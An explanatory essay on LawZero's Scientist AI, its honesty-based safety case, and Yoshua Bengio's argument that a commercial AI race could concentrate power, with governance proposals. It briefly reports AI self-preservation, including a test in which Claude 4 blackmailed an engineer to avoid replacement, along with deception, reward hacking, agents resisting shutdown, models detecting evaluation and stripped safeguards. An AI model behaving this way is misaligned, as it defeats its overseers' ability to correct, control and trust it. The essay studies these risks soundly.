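# LawZero's aim of AI as a global public good and Yoshua Bengio's concern about concentrated power

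## LawZero, Scientist AI and the meaning of a global public good

LawZero is a nonprofit AI safety organisation in Montréal. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it on 3 June 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, meaning that its safety comes from how its makers build and train it rather than from restrictions they add later. LawZero also holds that AI should be a global public good. Bengio worries about misuse by malicious people and loss of human control. He also fears that a race to advanced AI could leave a few companies, people or states with power that nobody else can check.

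Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. He helped create deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that today's AI relies on, and in 2019 he shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed his view of AI's dangers, and in 2023 he turned his research to safety, as Goldman recounted in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (2026).

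Yoshua Bengio began work on what became LawZero in the spring of 2024, according to Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Mila incubated the project, which became a Canadian nonprofit corporation in May 2025 and launched publicly a month later with a technical team of more than 15 researchers. LawZero's launch announcement (2025) described its mission as research and technical solutions for safe-by-design AI, with safety ahead of commercial imperatives. It cited evidence that leading models had begun to deceive people and act to preserve themselves. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced by a newer version. Philanthropists provided the initial funding, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026).

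### How Scientist AI would work

The leading AI companies are now building agents, which pursue goals by taking actions over many steps, while non-agentic systems only answer questions or make predictions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual training methods make capable agents hard to trust. Developers first train a model to imitate human text, and the model may pick up human drives along with human knowledge. They then reward it for results, which can reward cheating when cheating scores well. Staying switched on and having more resources help with almost any goal, so even an agent with a harmless goal may resist shutdown or gather resources.

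The proposed alternative, Scientist AI, has two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Each answer is a probability, given with the reasoning behind it. LawZero intends to train the system only to explain what people have observed, not to please users or get things done. Bengio compares it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. In this account, agency is a matter of degree and depends on a system's intelligence, its goals, and the range of actions open to it. Scientist AI is designed to be as intelligent as possible while having no goals and only a narrow range of actions.

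LawZero has three uses in mind for Scientist AI. The first is overseeing agents. If an agent proposed to install a software patch, an example from *AI Safety* (2026), Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the patch causes harm, and the surrounding software would block it if the risk were too high. The second is speeding up science, since a system that can explain data can also propose hypotheses and help researchers choose experiments. The third is studying AI risk, where the 2025 paper went further than the launch announcement and described a research tool for building superintelligent AI more safely.

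The design does not prevent deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues explain in the same paper that someone could turn the non-agentic predictor into part of an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to reach a goal, carrying out the answer and feeding back the result. They would rely on guardrails, security measures and law to stop this. LawZero does not mean to avoid agents permanently, since Bengio hopes eventually to build safe ones on the same foundation.

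### The safety case of July 2026

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues on 2 July 2026, gives the fullest argument for the design. It analyses a single component, the Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is found by starting with a prior probability for every statement and updating them all on a fixed dataset.

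The argument depends partly on how the data are represented. If a web page claims that a vaccine causes an illness, the dataset records that a particular author wrote this claim on a particular date. The Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true, treating its truth as one possible explanation of why the author wrote it. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs enter the dataset as facts. This step, called contextualisation, is meant to let the Predictor learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims.

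It also depends on what training may reward. Nobody may select or reward a version of the Predictor because of what happened after people used its answers. This rule is called consequence invariance. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training does not push it towards any of them. Separate, auditable code decides whether to release each answer, and withholds it if releasing it would raise the estimated probability of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

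Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, meaning one that raises the odds of that harm past an agreed limit in spite of the guardrail. The main theorem puts a ceiling on the chance of this:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. R should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's hypothetical example, a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot must misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users before the harm occurs. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of minus 20,000. C should be small because nothing in the training signal steers training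 towards the dangerous Predictors.

The proof takes only a few lines, and its result depends almost entirely on the assumptions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R directly, and that experiments could refute the claim that R is small but could not by themselves confirm it. They offer the chatbot figure only as an illustration, and it is not a reliable estimate because the mistakes of neural networks are seldom independent. A guardrail that misses one form of manipulation will probably miss it again with the next user. The guarantee also depends on the data, and even an honest Predictor will underestimate a hazard if the dataset contains too little about it.

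One example of harm in the paper is a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor. The theorem would apply to a Predictor that steered towards that outcome through its own coordinated errors. It would not apply to an owner who asks an honest Predictor for advice on gaining power, because deliberate misuse is outside the paper's scope. The designer also chooses which harm the guardrail checks for and how much risk to accept. Even complete technical success would therefore not settle who holds the system or who chooses its settings.

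As of late 2026, LawZero's theory is well ahead of its product. The safety case sets out requirements for contextualisation but no finished algorithm, and leaves empirical tests to future work. LawZero (2026) reported that the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing in July for training and evaluating core components at scale. Patriquin found that LawZero had about 40 staff that month. Their immediate goal was a guardrail that could attach to other companies' models, and they had not decided what the eventual product would be. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November. Even a working Scientist AI would be only one layer of protection, which *AI Safety* pairs with independent verification and operational controls across the whole system.

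### What makes a good public, and global

Economists call something a public good if it is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less of it for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can shut others out of the benefit, even if they have not paid. The eradication of smallpox is both. A child born today is safe from the disease without making any other child less safe, and no company or government can reserve that safety for those who paid for the vaccination campaigns. A public good is global when its benefits cross borders. Smallpox eradication meets this condition because it also benefits countries that contributed nothing.

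LawZero uses the phrase more loosely. In its launch announcement, it states the belief that AI "should be cultivated as a global public good", and adds "developed and used safely towards human flourishing". The added words cover how people should make AI and what they should use it for, but not who gets access or on what terms. A company could develop a medical model with great care, use it only to treat disease, and charge more than most hospitals can afford. That model would arguably meet LawZero's wording but fail the test of non-excludability. A dangerous model that anyone can download comes much closer to the economist's definition but plainly fails LawZero's.

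The phrase "global public good" is best read as an aim, and it doesn't specify how LawZero will share its work. Bengio told Goldman in January 2026 that this was one of the difficult decisions LawZero would have to make.

AI as a whole does not fit the economist's definition neatly either. A trained model is a file, and copying it takes nothing from the person who already has it. But running the model takes scarce computing time, and time spent on one user's question is not available for another's. The developer also decides whether to release the file to outsiders.

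### Degrees of openness

A developer can share several things, in almost any combination. The most important is usually the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the trained model.

| What the developer shares | What others can do | What the developer can still keep |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Study and criticise the method, or try to rebuild the system | Everything needed to run it |
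| Code | Inspect the software, reuse it and change it | The trained model and the data |
| Weights | Run the model on their own computers and alter it | The training data and the training code |
| Training data | Check what the model learned from, or train another on it | The trained model and the training code |
| Access to a hosted model, paid or free | Send questions and receive answers | The model itself, the price, the rules of use and the power to cut users off |

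Papers come closest to a true public good, because any number of people can use the ideas in them and nobody can withdraw them once they are published. Hosted access is the furthest from one, even when it is free, because the developer runs the model on its own machines and can refuse a user or a whole country at any time. Open weights fall in between, because nobody can recall them after release but only people with enough computing power can use them.

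The papers alone would not let another group rebuild Scientist AI, since they contain no finished method for contextualising the data. Releasing the data would let outsiders test one of the safety case's assumptions, that nobody has engineered the dataset to tilt the Predictor's answers. Releasing the weights would allow independent study of the Predictor, but the guardrail is separate code, so anyone with the weights could run the Predictor without it. Hosted access would keep the guardrail in place, but LawZero would decide who may use the system.

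## How a commercial race could concentrate economic and political power

Bengio fears that even a safe, obedient AI could concentrate power dangerously, because the danger depends on who gives it instructions and whether anyone else is still strong enough to object. He has made different parts of this argument since 2017 in essays, a policy paper, a blog post and interviews. Together, these parts form a six-step argument.

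### The argument step by step

1. Intelligence gives power. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024), Bengio starts from the basics of AI, which he describes as the ability to answer questions correctly and achieve goals. Suppose someone builds a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people at almost every mental task. Whoever chooses its questions and goals would then have stronger scientific, psychological and planning abilities than any other organisation.

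2. Few can build the most advanced AI, because it costs billions of dollars. "Very few organizations and very few countries will be able to do it," Bengio told CNBC in an interview that Futurism reported, adding that this was already the case.

3. Racing rewards speed over safety and oversight. A company keeps the profit from an early release, while the whole world shares the risk of a catastrophe. Bengio compares this, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), to the way fossil fuel companies treated the climate. Good intentions do not remove the pressure. At a 2026 summit in Copenhagen he said that racing is "a question of survival" even for companies with well-meaning leaders, according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*.

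4. The leader's advantage may compound. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the developer can then run many copies of the model at once. If it were as good at AI research as a laboratory's best few people, Bengio estimates in the policy paper, the laboratory would gain the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of researchers. They could build a better model, which would speed up work on the one after it. He cites experts who think the move from human-level AI to superintelligence could take anywhere from a few months to a few years.

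5. Economic power becomes political and military power. Whoever controls the first superintelligence might use cyberattacks, political influence or military force to stop others from building their own. In the blog post, Bengio also warns that companies could use advanced AI to co-opt their governments, and that governments could use it to oppress their people.

6. Elections, courts and rivals can then no longer check that power. Modern democracy, in Bengio's account, grew up in a world where no single person could easily defeat a majority who were able to communicate and coordinate. A superintelligence could end that balance. In Robert Wiblin's interview with Bengio, recorded in April 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that a dictatorship equipped with AI would be much harder to remove than the fascist and Soviet regimes were. Its rulers could watch everyone, shape public opinion,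 and find and kill their opponents.

The first three steps mostly describe AI as it is now. The other three depend on more capable systems, and Bengio acknowledges that there is no guarantee these scenarios will come about. He argues for acting anyway because so much is at stake. Suppose, for illustration, that someone accepts the first three steps and gives each of the others an even chance, provided the one before it has happened. The whole outcome would then have a probability of one in eight, which few people would knowingly accept as the risk of losing democratic government.

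### Why both developers choose to race

Bengio told Wiblin that companies and countries face problems like the prisoner's dilemma from game theory, in which each side makes the best choice for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen in AI.

Two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth 10. Each can be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one is fast, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Going fast also makes an accident more likely, and an accident would hurt the whole industry, so each developer that goes fast lowers each developer's payoff by 2.

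| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| A is fast | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 by being careful and 6 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets nothing by being careful and 1 by going fast. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 1, although each would have got 5 if both had been careful. The table leaves out the harm an accident would do to the public, which could be far larger than these payoffs.

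The result depends on how much of the market the winner takes. With these accident costs, going fast is the better choice only if a lone fast developer captures more than 7 of the 10. If it captured only 6, both developers would choose to be careful. Two of Bengio's steps therefore reinforce each other, because a compounding lead makes the prize bigger, which makes the race harder to leave. If a regulator fined every fast developer 2, the incentive to go fast would disappear, because being careful would be the better choice whatever the rival did. In Copenhagen, Bengio similarly concluded that the way out is for democracies to make rules that apply to all the companies.

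Real developers have more options than the two in the table. They compete repeatedly, so each can reward a rival for being cautious or retaliate if it rushes, and some customers will pay more for a product they trust. The example explains why well-meaning people might race, but it cannot show how strong the pressure to race is.

Bengio gives some evidence of that pressure in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, his open letter of October 2026 to the companies' employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just given speeches to the UN Security Council that he calls very similar to his own. Yet he says the pace towards self-improving AI is relentless. He grants that the companies' leaders face real constraints from shareholders, profit incentives and the race they believe they are in. Their defenders argue that China must not build such AI first, and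 each American company claims that only it would deploy the technology morally. Bengio rejects both arguments because he thinks no country or company is ready to build this AI safely.

The letter cites as a precedent the United States' 1946 offer to place the atomic bomb under international control. The plan failed within a year because, according to Bengio, neither side would leave the race first. His main concern in the letter is losing control of AI, so the letter supports the claim about racing more than the claims about political power.

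### From antitrust to three global risks

Bengio was worried about concentrated power well before he turned to AI safety. In 2017 he told Axios that the concentration of wealth leads to the concentration of power, and that monopoly is therefore "dangerous for democracy". Axios presented this as a call to split up the largest technology companies, in an article titled *Artificial intelligence pioneer calls for the breakup of Big Tech*. When the reporter asked whether governments should do that, Bengio said they should enforce antitrust law.

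His reasoning at the time was mostly ordinary economics. A company with more customers collects more data, which improves its products and attracts more customers. The best laboratories also attract the best scientists. He thought AI "naturally lends itself to a winner take all". His argument did not depend on machines that could outthink people or do research on their own.

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, a 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio warned that a few individuals in control of superhuman AI would have "a level of power never before seen in human history". He also argued that concentrated power makes other AI disasters more likely. In his view, a dictator faces no checks and tends to act too confidently on a single interpretation of events, while a democracy considers many interpretations before it decides. Dictators also care more about keeping power than about preventing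 harm, so Bengio expects them to take more dangerous risks with AI. His argument describes tendencies, and democracies have also made reckless decisions.

The 2023 essay also warns that if governments license only a few laboratories to work on the most dangerous systems, the people who run those laboratories may gain too much power. A rule meant to prevent a catastrophe could therefore contribute to the concentration of power Bengio fears.

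In December 2025 he published *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* in the Digitalist Papers, a series of essays from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. It names three categories of catastrophic risk:

- destructive chaos caused by weak actors, such as a terrorist group that uses AI to help make a biological weapon;
- concentration of power among strong actors, such as a company or state that uses AI to dominate everyone else;
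- loss of control to rogue AIs, which pursue goals that people did not give them or can no longer change.

Distinguishing the three dangers is useful because a remedy for one can make another worse. Keeping dangerous models secret makes them harder for terrorists to obtain, but leaves fewer people in control of them. Racing to stay ahead of a hostile state may prevent that state from dominating, but gives developers less time to make their systems safe. Bengio warned in the 2024 policy paper that addressing some of these dangers and not others could be "a monumental mistake".

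Bengio has since revised his view of the two dangers' relative likelihood, telling Wiblin that a dictatorship built with AI was "probably even more likely" than loss of control. He explained that he now sees a technical path to avoiding unintended loss of control. His view changed because he thinks that danger has shrunk, and he offered no new evidence that the risk of dictatorship had grown. His judgement also relies on the Scientist AI research, whose guarantees rest on assumptions that nobody has fully tested. Someone who doubts those assumptions has less reason to rank the two dangers as he does.

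At the Copenhagen summit, Bengio said that within a few years economies could depend on AI as completely as they now depend on oil, and that if two countries control it, "they will basically call the shots" (transcript in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI power*). The comparison fits hosted models better than open-weight ones, because a supplier can cut off a hosted model, while a country can keep using open weights for as long as it has the computers.

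### Who controls the frontier

The best-supported part of the argument is that frontier AI is expensive to build. LawZero itself had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026, according to Wiblin, while a Scientist AI on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. The C$300 million that Canada and Germany have since committed would not cover that cost either. If one of the world's best-known AI researchers needs help from several governments to get near the frontier, an ordinary university or a small country has little chance of reaching it alone.

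The companies also own much of what anyone would need to catch up. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that AI companies "control large datacenters, train frontier models" and have the most expertise in using those models. He added that some of them are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people and might be able to influence them. City AM's *How seriously should we take Anthropic founder’s ‘civilisational threat’ essay?* quotes him as saying that the governance of these companies "deserves a lot of scrutiny".

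A very small group of people can control such a company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. A small body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors.

This arrangement is clear evidence of concentrated control inside one company, but much weaker evidence of concentrated power over society, because Anthropic still has to obey the law and compete for customers. It could weaken one of the pressures Bengio describes, since trustees who gain nothing from the company's profits are freer to put safety first. But the public has no say in who the trustees are.

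There is less evidence that a lead compounds. The leading companies are trying to have their current models design the next ones, and Bengio asked them in the Wiblin interview to stop, because nobody can yet be sure that those models are honest. Even if they succeed, hundreds of thousands of automated researchers would still have to share the same chips for their experiments. If chips limit progress, a laboratory with a hundred times as many researchers might move only a few times faster. A rival a few months behind would soon have automated researchers of its own. A lead could become decisive only if it grew faster than rivals could copy, buy or steal the advances behind it.

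### Whether competition disperses power

The main reason to doubt Bengio's conclusion is that rivals keep up with each other. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models at or near the frontier. A customer who dislikes one company's prices or rules can move to another, and no company can use its model to dominate the others while their models are about as good. The race itself is evidence for this view, since companies would have little reason to race so hard if one had already won.

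Open weights strengthen the objection. Chinese developers release capable models that anyone, including American businesses, can download and build on. Airbnb, for example, has used Alibaba's Qwen model in its customer service. A business that can use these models does not depend on OpenAI or Anthropic for its AI. Free downloads would make it harder for a monopolist to keep customers dependent and prices high.

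Having an open-weight model does not give anyone control of the frontier, or of the computing power needed to reach it. A company that downloads a Chinese model can run and adapt it, but cannot train the next one. If the developer stops releasing weights, users will be left with a model that falls further behind every month. A model several months old may be adequate for answering travellers' questions, but those months could decide the outcome for a government trying to defend its networks against the newest model. If the realistic choice is between American and Chinese developers, companies in two countries still make the most important decisions, which is the situation Bengio warned about in Copenhagen.

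The number of competitors could also fall. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Brookings Institution, November 2026), Tom Wheeler warns that a crash in AI investment, like those that hit the railroads, could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Anyone who relies on competition to limit power therefore has to explain how the weaker competitors would survive.

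Competition is spreading the use of AI very widely and has so far kept any one company from pulling far ahead, but it has done much less to spread the ability to build frontier models. Bengio also argues that competition between close rivals creates the pressure to race. He wants many parties to share control of powerful AI under common rules, so that they do not have to race one another.

### Which steps others accept

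Several writers have reached similar conclusions by other routes. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview of the problem posted on the forum LessWrong, gives two main reasons why AI could centralise power. One is runaway AI research that gives somebody a decisive lead, which is close to Bengio's idea of a compounding advantage. The other, which the post treats as the main cause, is the automation of work.

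Rulers have always depended on soldiers who can refuse to fire, officials who can delay orders, and workers who can strike. If AI does their jobs, these people lose that leverage, and rulers no longer have to listen to them. In the post's economic terms, capital replaces labour, and far fewer people own capital than can work. This explains more clearly than Bengio does how economic power could become political power, which is the least certain part of his argument. It also depends on a demanding condition, that AI replaces most of the people whose cooperation a government needs, including the police and the army. Otherwise, a ruler would still depend on human mechanics, guards and clerks, who could refuse to cooperate.

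*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026) describes a path that requires less dramatic technology. Much as Bengio does, it lists concentration of power as a separate risk alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control. In one version, extreme inequality splits the population into a permanent underclass and an overclass that holds most of the wealth and political power. In another, bad actors use AI to turn democracies into authoritarian states. The first could happen gradually, without a coup or one company far ahead of the rest, so close competition between developers would not be enough to prevent it.

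Some writers also think that safer AI would not solve the problem. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay on the risks of advanced AI, argues that safeguards built into AI systems do nothing to stop power from concentrating, because this can happen simply through people using the systems. The LessWrong post assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want, and still finds a serious danger.

The people making these arguments already take advanced AI seriously, and their agreement is no substitute for evidence that the later steps will happen. They also differ over whom to fear most. Amodei puts AI companies at the bottom of his list of those who might abuse AI's power, below non-democratic countries with large data centres, while City AM suggests that some readers would put these companies at the top. Bengio does not rank potential abusers in his 2024 blog post, where he writes that no single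 person, corporation or government should be able to abuse the power of advanced AI at the expense of the common good.

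## What managing AI as a global public good would require

The economist's two tests for a public good give a different result for each part of AI. The table applies them to safety research, model weights, the computing power that runs models, and protection from catastrophe.

| | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can anyone be shut out? |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | No | No |
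| Model weights | No | Yes, until the developer releases them |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes |
| Protection from catastrophe | No | No |

Published safety research meets both tests for a public good, so few people have a commercial reason to pay for it. Suppose a research programme would cost 100 and be worth 20 to each of ten countries. Together they would gain 200, but no country would spend 100 to gain 20, and each would prefer that the other nine pay. Within a country, the government solves this problem with taxes, but there is no world government to tax countries, so the money has to come from philanthropists or from countries that agree on how much each will contribute.

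*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls AI models "impure public goods" because released weights are useless without chips and electricity. It compares the models to a library whose books are free but so numerous that most visitors have to hire a private guide to find one.

Computing power fails both tests for a public good, and two countries hold most of it. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has another 15%, according to UN panel figures reported by Greater Belize. Each use of shared computing power costs more money. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants at a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed regional pools of GPUs, the chips that run most AI. A pool would still need rules about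 whose work goes first.

Protection from catastrophe passes both tests, but one careless developer can undo the others' efforts. Economists call this kind of good a weakest-link good. For example, each of five developers might have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year if it is careful and a 10% chance if it is careless. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 5% when all five are careful and between 13% and 14% when one is careless. Rich countries can fund safety research for everyone, but they cannot take precautions for a rival's laboratory, so every company and state able to build a dangerous system has to take part.

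### Why a safe system can still concentrate power

Suppose a security ministry has a completely honest AI that only answers questions. The ministry asks which of 5,000 activists are most likely to organise a strike next month, and which police officers would refuse to arrest them. More accurate answers are more useful to the ministry. A ruler who fears that an AI will lie or disobey cannot safely rely on it to run the police, so making the AI trustworthy removes some limit on what the ruler can do.

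In *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, Bengio (2024) separates the question of who will hold the power of AGI, and for what ends, from the question of whether anyone knows how to control machines smarter than people. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues that fear of malicious superintelligence has overshadowed the political danger. He describes an unlikely but very harmful outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

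Bengio and his co-authors only partly answer this in their technical papers. They rely on guardrails, security measures and law to prevent deliberate misuse. These defences work best against outsiders, such as thieves and terrorists, because the system's lawful owner sets up the guardrail and employs the security staff, and a government owner can also change the law.

### A network of public-good laboratories

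Bengio gave a fuller answer almost two years before LawZero's launch, when he published a plan for who should own such systems. His short summary, *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, presents it as a "plan B" in case regulation fails, and his 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy* gives the details. Because some countries will have weak rules and some criminals will ignore strong ones, he wants laboratories to develop defensive AIs that could counter rogue AIs. A rogue AI might, for example, coordinate millions of computer viruses in an attack too complex for human defenders to follow.

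The laboratories would be independent nonprofits in several democracies, funded mostly by governments. Their only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AIs, and their rules would forbid them from using AI for military or economic dominance. Bengio rules out companies because investors expect growing revenue, which can conflict with safety. For instance, an AI that cannot act by itself is safer but leads to fewer products. He also rules out direct government control because a government might use the technology against other countries or its opponents at home.

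An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set their governance and safety standards, and possibly pool their computing and some of their funding. It would work with a separate body, representing all countries, including nondemocratic ones, that would set safety standards for everyone. A link to the United Nations would help keep a few rich countries from holding all the power. Bengio wants democratic governments to jointly authorise and oversee this arrangement, but he does not explain how countries would vote or what other countries could do if a host government seized its laboratory.

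Bengio wants more than one laboratory for several reasons. If one member country stopped being a democracy, the others would still have AI of similar strength. Different teams would try different approaches and build on one another's results, as academic groups did with deep learning. And if one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, the rogue AI would face several other AIs at least as capable.

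That last reason is weaker than it looks, because laboratories that share their methods may also share their mistakes. The flaw that made one AI go rogue could then be present in the others. Each extra laboratory also gives spies another place to steal from. Bengio does not weigh these risks against the benefits.

Much of the work would be secret. In Bengio's view, published defences would help criminals, or a rogue AI with access to the internet, design attacks to get around them. The laboratories would share their defensive methods and any advances in AI capabilities with one another, but not with the public. They would pass on safe applications in medicine or climate research to universities and companies, and would probably give some safety methods to every country. The research would therefore be what economists call a club good, meaning that members can share it without using it up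 and can keep others out. Only the protection it provides would be a global public good. Secrecy would also make democratic oversight harder, because voters would have to rely on inspectors to judge the work.

A public project like this could itself concentrate power in states. Governments would provide most of the funding, and the laboratories would work closely with national security agencies to deploy their defences. As a safeguard, Bengio proposes that several democracies negotiate the funding together, so that they can agree to rule out any attempt at dominance and hold one another to that agreement.

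Tan and colleagues, who want publicly funded AI infrastructure, accept that political capture is a valid concern. They cite GPS to show that public institutions can produce remarkable technology, and CERN, the European physics laboratory, to show that such institutions can resist capture. GPS is a mixed example, because the US military built it and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. CERN is closer to Bengio's plan, since many states govern it together. But its particle discoveries give no member a way to dominate the others, so governments have had much less reason to capture it.

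### From shared laboratories to shared rules

The network would not cover most AI development, and Bengio's later proposals deal more with rules for everyone. In his December 2025 Digitalist Papers essay, he argues that societies can flourish with transformative AI only if they recognise that its risks are global and manage it as a global public good. In slides from a talk that year, he opposes leaving artificial general intelligence (AGI) "solely" to market forces and national competition, and calls for treaties backed by software and hardware that can verify compliance, similar to past efforts to prevent nuclear war. His use of "public good" is thus mainly about who makes the decisions rather than who can enjoy the benefits, which is the focus of the economist's definition.

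Bengio made his most specific demands in September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. He argued that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is both safe to train and safe to deploy. He also wants developers to hold licences, carry liability insurance and report every security incident.

Insurance would make carelessness expensive, much like the fine in the earlier example of two racing developers. Insurers could cover the losses from a hacked bank, but none could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. Licensing is harder to reconcile with Bengio's 2023 warning about leaving too much power with a few laboratories, and the speech does not address this conflict. Licensing would be consistent with the warning only if regulators also checked who controls a laboratory and what its owners may do with the AI. If they check only safety,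 the cost of proving it will probably drive out small developers first.

These rules depend on independent experts having access to the systems. In an October 2026 letter, Bengio and more than 400 others called for an international body to set standards for containment, meaning ways to stop an AI from getting out of its test environment. Developers would report failures to this body, which would eventually make them public, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026). In a separate letter, Hinton and more than 100 other experts asked for independent evaluators inside every frontier AI company. One signatory, the former Anthropic researcher David Duvenaud, said the evaluators would need deep access and protection from retaliation, according to *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao,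 2026).

Even auditors with full access could miss a danger. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Transformer's article *Yoshua Bengio*, citing a safety review with contributions from 100 experts, reports that models can increasingly detect that people are studying them, which makes tests before release less reliable. A safety audit also would not normally cover political power. To assess that, auditors would need to know who gives the system its most important instructions and what those people use it to do.

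According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Bengio also co-chairs the UN's independent scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa, and the panel's 40 members assess the technology's effects.

On 23 November 2026, at the summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The framework, which he wants states to develop within a year, would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that need it (UN News Service, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must also extend to the companies that build these systems (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation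 to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). His request is not binding, and he leaves office at the end of December.

He described a shift of power from states to "a small number of companies and persons", which is close to Bengio's concern. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted countries that buy AI to be able to cut off a supplier's models in an emergency. This "kill switch" would help if a model began attacking a Barbadian bank, but not if the supplier cut off Barbados's access. It would also give the country no say in how the next model is built.

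### Whether rival powers would cooperate

About 90% of the measured computing power is in the United States and China, so an effective agreement could start with very few signatures, but the rivalry between the two countries makes one harder to reach. Bengio acknowledged to the Security Council that trust among its members was fragile, but said "The race threatens every nation."

That argument is strongest for loss of control, because neither government gains from an AI that obeys nobody. It is weaker for concentrated power, because a government that expects to win the race may prefer dominance to sharing, and one that expects to lose may sign an agreement and then cheat.

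Verification could make cheating harder. Inspectors cannot count the copies of a model, but the chips and electricity needed to train a frontier model are difficult to hide. An agreement could therefore limit inspections to the largest data centres. These inspections would become less effective if better methods let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips, because inspectors would have to check many more sites.

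Bengio's network could also make cooperation harder. A government outside it might see a group of democracies secretly building the world's strongest defensive AI as another competitor in the race. Sharing safety methods with every country would ease that suspicion a little, but the laboratories would still keep their most capable systems to themselves.

### The dispute over open weights

Releasing a model's weights looks like the quickest way to share AI, and it doesn't require a treaty. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) examines the case for it. Outside researchers can find flaws that the developer missed or kept quiet about. Release also makes businesses less dependent on a supplier and lets start-ups build on a model without paying to train their own. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would be safer than closed ones and could overtake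 them, as the free operating system Linux overtook many of its commercial rivals.

Supporters of open weights can also use Bengio's own argument. If it is dangerous for a few companies to control AI, then leaving the weights with those companies is part of the danger. The Chinese vice minister Shan Zhongde made a related point at a meeting covered in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), saying that open source belongs to the global community.

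Releasing a model's weights spreads less power than it may seem to. Nobel and colleagues explain that outsiders cannot use the weights to develop a true successor without the training data. Meta's licence for its open-weight model Llama 3.2 also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission to use it. Tan and colleagues found that well-funded companies had trained all of the strongest and most popular open models. In late May 2025, one version of Llama had about 6 million monthly downloads on a leading model-sharing site, compared with 29,000 for OLMo 2-7B, a model from a nonprofit.

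The danger is that nobody can take a release back. A company can close the account of a customer it finds using its hosted model to plan a biological attack, but it cannot cut off someone running a downloaded copy. Nobel and colleagues report that a determined attacker can remove a model's safeguards for less than $200.

Bengio sees dangers in both restricting and openly releasing very powerful AI systems. In 2023 he wrote that restricting their open release could harm democracy by concentrating power. But he also wanted his own network to keep its advances secret, and his 2026 proposals would require developers to prove that a system is safe before they deploy it. For open weights, that should mean proving that the model is safe even after other people have removed its safeguards and retrained it. A small translation model could probably meet that standard, but a model that can design dangerous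 viruses could not, however carefully its developer had trained it to refuse.

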